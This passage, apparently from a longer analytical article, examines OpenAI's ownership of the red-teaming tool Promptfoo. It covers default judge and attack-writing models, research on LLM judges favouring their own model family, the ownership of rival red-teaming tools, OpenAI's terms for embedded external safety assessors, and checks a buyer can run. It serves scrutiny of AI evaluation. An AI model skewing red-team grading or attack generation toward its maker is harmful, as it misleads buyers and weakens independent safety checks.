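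Langfuse, a competitor, would gain if Promptfoo's users worried about OpenAI, yet its migration guide, which describes Promptfoo as of July 2026, doesn't mention the new owner. In the guide, Langfuse says teams leave because Promptfoo keeps test results apart from records of the live application. It even advises them to keep Promptfoo for red teaming, which Langfuse doesn't offer. Perhaps Langfuse's customers weren't asking about neutrality, or the company thought engineers would be more convinced by a practical argument.

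### Default models and biased judges

Promptfoo used OpenAI's models by default before OpenAI bought the company. TinyFish noted in its comment on the deal that the default red team grader "already" ran on GPT-5. The same setting seems to control which model writes the attacks, so GPT-5 probably wrote them by default before the deal too. Promptfoo still named GPT-5 as the default for writing attacks in July 2026, but this is poor evidence that OpenAI has changed the tool to suit itself.

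That default will soon have to change, if it hasn't already, because OpenAI is about to retire GPT-5. Another OpenAI model would be the simplest replacement. Choosing a model based on the user's access keys would be more neutral, and Promptfoo already does this for evals.

That method is more neutral than the old GPT-4 default, since Promptfoo can choose a different judge model for an API key from Anthropic, Google or Mistral. But a team comparing several suppliers has several keys on the same machine, so the choice of judge depends on Promptfoo's order of priority.

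Promptfoo says a developer can also grade with a login for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its documentation for judges lists a Codex login, but not a Claude Code login, among the credentials that can select a default automatically. The list only gives examples, so the omission may not reflect a real difference.

The choice of judge matters because language models may prefer replies from models in their own family. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by comparing models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

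Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggest in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models may favour their own writing because they recognise it. They trained models to recognise their own summaries, and as the models improved, their preference for those summaries grew. A model acting as a judge may therefore favour its own writing even if nobody tells it who wrote what.

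A judge that scores its own replies higher could also be fair, if those replies are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate bias from real differences in quality, across more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and replies and nine judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own replies too high, and they also favoured replies from other models made by the same company.

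All of these judges are now old, and the studies mostly concern answer quality. The refund eval's question about politeness is similarly subjective, but "Did the agent issue the refund?" is much less subjective, so the bias is probably smaller there. Nobody appears to have measured this bias in Promptfoo's red team graders.

A judge model can favour its own maker's models no matter who owns the testing tool. A GPT judge could have done so when Promptfoo was independent, and a Claude judge could do so today. Ownership matters if it makes OpenAI less willing to choose a different default judge.

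It is even less clear how the model writing the attacks affects a comparison. GPT might be better at finding weaknesses in models that resemble it, which would make OpenAI's models look worse. Or it might write the kinds of attacks it was trained to resist. The shop could have two companies' models write attacks for the same agent and see whether the ranking changes.

### Who owns the alternatives?

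Sacra named Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security as neutral alternatives to Promptfoo. Larger companies had bought the first two before OpenAI announced its deal. Those two still avoid OpenAI's particular conflict of interest, because their owners' main business is security, not language models.

| Tool or company | Owner | Owner's interest in language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, which bought it in 2025 | Sells security products for them |
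| SPLX | Zscaler, which bought it in 2025 | Sells security products for them |
| Lakera | Check Point, which agreed to buy it in 2025 | Sells security products for them |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, a database company, which bought it in 2026 | Sells tools to companies that use them |
| Garak | NVIDIA | Sells chips to model makers and publishes its own models |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Makes its own models and has a large stake in OpenAI |
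| Inspect | Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests them for the government |

Noma Security was an independent start-up when it raised $100 million in 2025. Buyers should check who currently owns any tool they consider, since ownership in this field changes quickly.

A security company that sells filters to block attacks has a different incentive. It may gain when its scanner finds many weaknesses, because each one is a reason to buy the filter. Its scans might therefore exaggerate the danger for every model. That would distort a comparison between GPT and Claude less than bias toward one model would, but it could lead the shop to pay for protection it doesn't need.

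Switching from Promptfoo to PyRIT wouldn't clearly avoid OpenAI's influence either, because Microsoft, which owns PyRIT, has a stake in OpenAI and profits when OpenAI does well.

Inspect is the clearest example of a tool that no model maker or security company owns. UK AISI's *Model Providers* shows how to use it with GPT-6 Luna, and it also supports models from other companies. It is mainly a framework for evals written in Python. A shop could build its refund tests with it, but that would take more work than using Promptfoo's ready-made plugins. UK AISI also relies on model makers for early access to their models, so it has some ties to them.

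### OpenAI's rules for outside assessors

OpenAI accepts that it needs outside checks on the safety of its own models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that third-party assessments protect against blind spots and help confirm safety claims. In September 2026, OpenAI added that assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions" about its safeguards (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

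On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project in some detail, which allows a comparison with Promptfoo.

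| | Transluce's assessment of OpenAI | Promptfoo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | None from OpenAI, which covers computing costs | OpenAI owns the company |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI can screen the assessors for them | No public policy, apparently |
| Disputes | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Contributors have no formal appeal |
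| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI controls the official code and documentation |
| Disclosure of limits | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined | No equivalent |

These rules fall far short of complete independence. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides what they can see and forbids them to publish results about models that it uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

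Some earlier terms were stricter. When the research organisation METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

The November terms let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. According to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

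Mowshowitz relays a report that, besides acquiring Promptfoo, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

Promptfoo doesn't need all the same rules, because its users can see more for themselves. Readers of an assessor's report can't repeat tests on OpenAI's internal models, so they have to trust the assessor. But the shop runs Promptfoo on its own agent and can read every attack and reply. If Promptfoo published a ranking of GPT, Claude and Gemini, its readers would be much closer to the position of the assessor's readers, because they would rely on tests designed by employees of OpenAI, whose own model is being ranked.

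OpenAI could adopt the most useful of these rules with little difficulty and without giving up control of the project. Promptfoo could state in every model comparison that OpenAI owns it, publish the models' raw replies, and keep a public list of changes to its default models with the reason for each. These steps would make it easier for outsiders to catch a bias.

### Checks a buyer can make

Without settling the argument about OpenAI's motives, a buyer can test whether its choice of supplier depends on Promptfoo's defaults, starting with the default judge model.

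Suppose the shop saves 100 replies from its agent running on GPT and 100 from the same agent running on Claude. It has both GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grade all 200, using Promptfoo's `--grader` option to change the judge. The results might look like this:

| Judge | Passes for GPT's 100 replies | Passes for Claude's 100 replies | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 84 | 8 points in GPT's favour |
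| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 | 86 | None |

The gap between the two numbers changes by eight points between judges, so the ranking depends on which judge grades. A judge that was equally strict with everyone would lower both numbers in its row without changing the gap.

The next step is to look at the replies on which the judges disagree. Suppose there are 14, eight written by GPT and six by Claude. Of GPT's eight, GPT-6 Sol alone passed seven and Claude alone passed one. Of Claude's six, GPT-6 Sol alone passed two and Claude alone passed four. The standard error of the eight-point change would be about 3.7 points, so chance would be an unlikely but possible explanation.

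The table can't show which judge is wrong, since either could be favouring its own model family. Someone at the shop should read the 14 replies without seeing which model wrote them or how the judges voted. This might take half an hour. If the shop is choosing only between GPT and Claude, it could also use a judge from a third company, such as Google.

The attacks need a separate check, because comparing two judges wouldn't reveal whether GPT resisted an attack because it had seen it in training. The shop can run a smaller comparison with another tool, or ask a few employees to write 50 attacks of their own. If GPT has a clear lead on Promptfoo's attacks and none on the others, the lead probably reflects the attacks more than the model. With only 50 attacks per model, the shop should ignore small differences.

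A buyer can also check whether the grading changes over time. The shop could keep its 200 saved replies, with a person's verdict on each, and grade them again whenever it updates Promptfoo. If the new version passes more of GPT's replies but the same number of Claude's, the shop should find out why before relying on another comparison. Hosted graders can change without an update to the program, so the shop should also repeat the check before any large purchase.
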